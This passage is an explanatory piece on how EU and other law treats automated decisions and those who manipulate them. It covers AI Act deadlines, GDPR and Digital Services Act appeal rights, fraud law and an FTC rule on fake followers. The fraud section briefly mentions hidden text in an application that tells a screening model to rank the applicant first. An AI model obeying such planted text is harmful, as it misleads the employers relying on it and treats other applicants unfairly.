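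These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, including software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness or helps public authorities judge the health risk of someone who wants to enter the EU. The later date is for AI in products that already need outside approval, including medical devices such as ChestLink. Ordinary dating and music recommenders aren't on the high-risk list. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce certain serious risks, including those from deliberate manipulation of their service.

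European law also limits automatic rejection. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. If such a decision is allowed under the exceptions for contracts or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge a suspension, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. A company that automatically acted on the 585 flags in the example could therefore anger 495 customers and face legal trouble.

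Fraud law applies to people who manipulate these systems, usually regardless of their technique. Smith was convicted of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which needs no special rule about recommenders. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, so a cheat can't escape by arguing that no human was deceived. A fake X-ray or an invented degree easily counts as a false statement. Hidden text that only tells a model to rank an applicant first is harder to prosecute on that basis, although an employer can still reject the applicant for it.

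Consumer law covers some conduct that is hard to prosecute as fraud. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying or selling fake followers, views or plays to misrepresent influence for a commercial purpose, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that they were fake. Companies are also responsible for their own claims. A dating app that calls profiles "verified" after checking only a face may mislead users who take the badge as proof of age, job or honesty.
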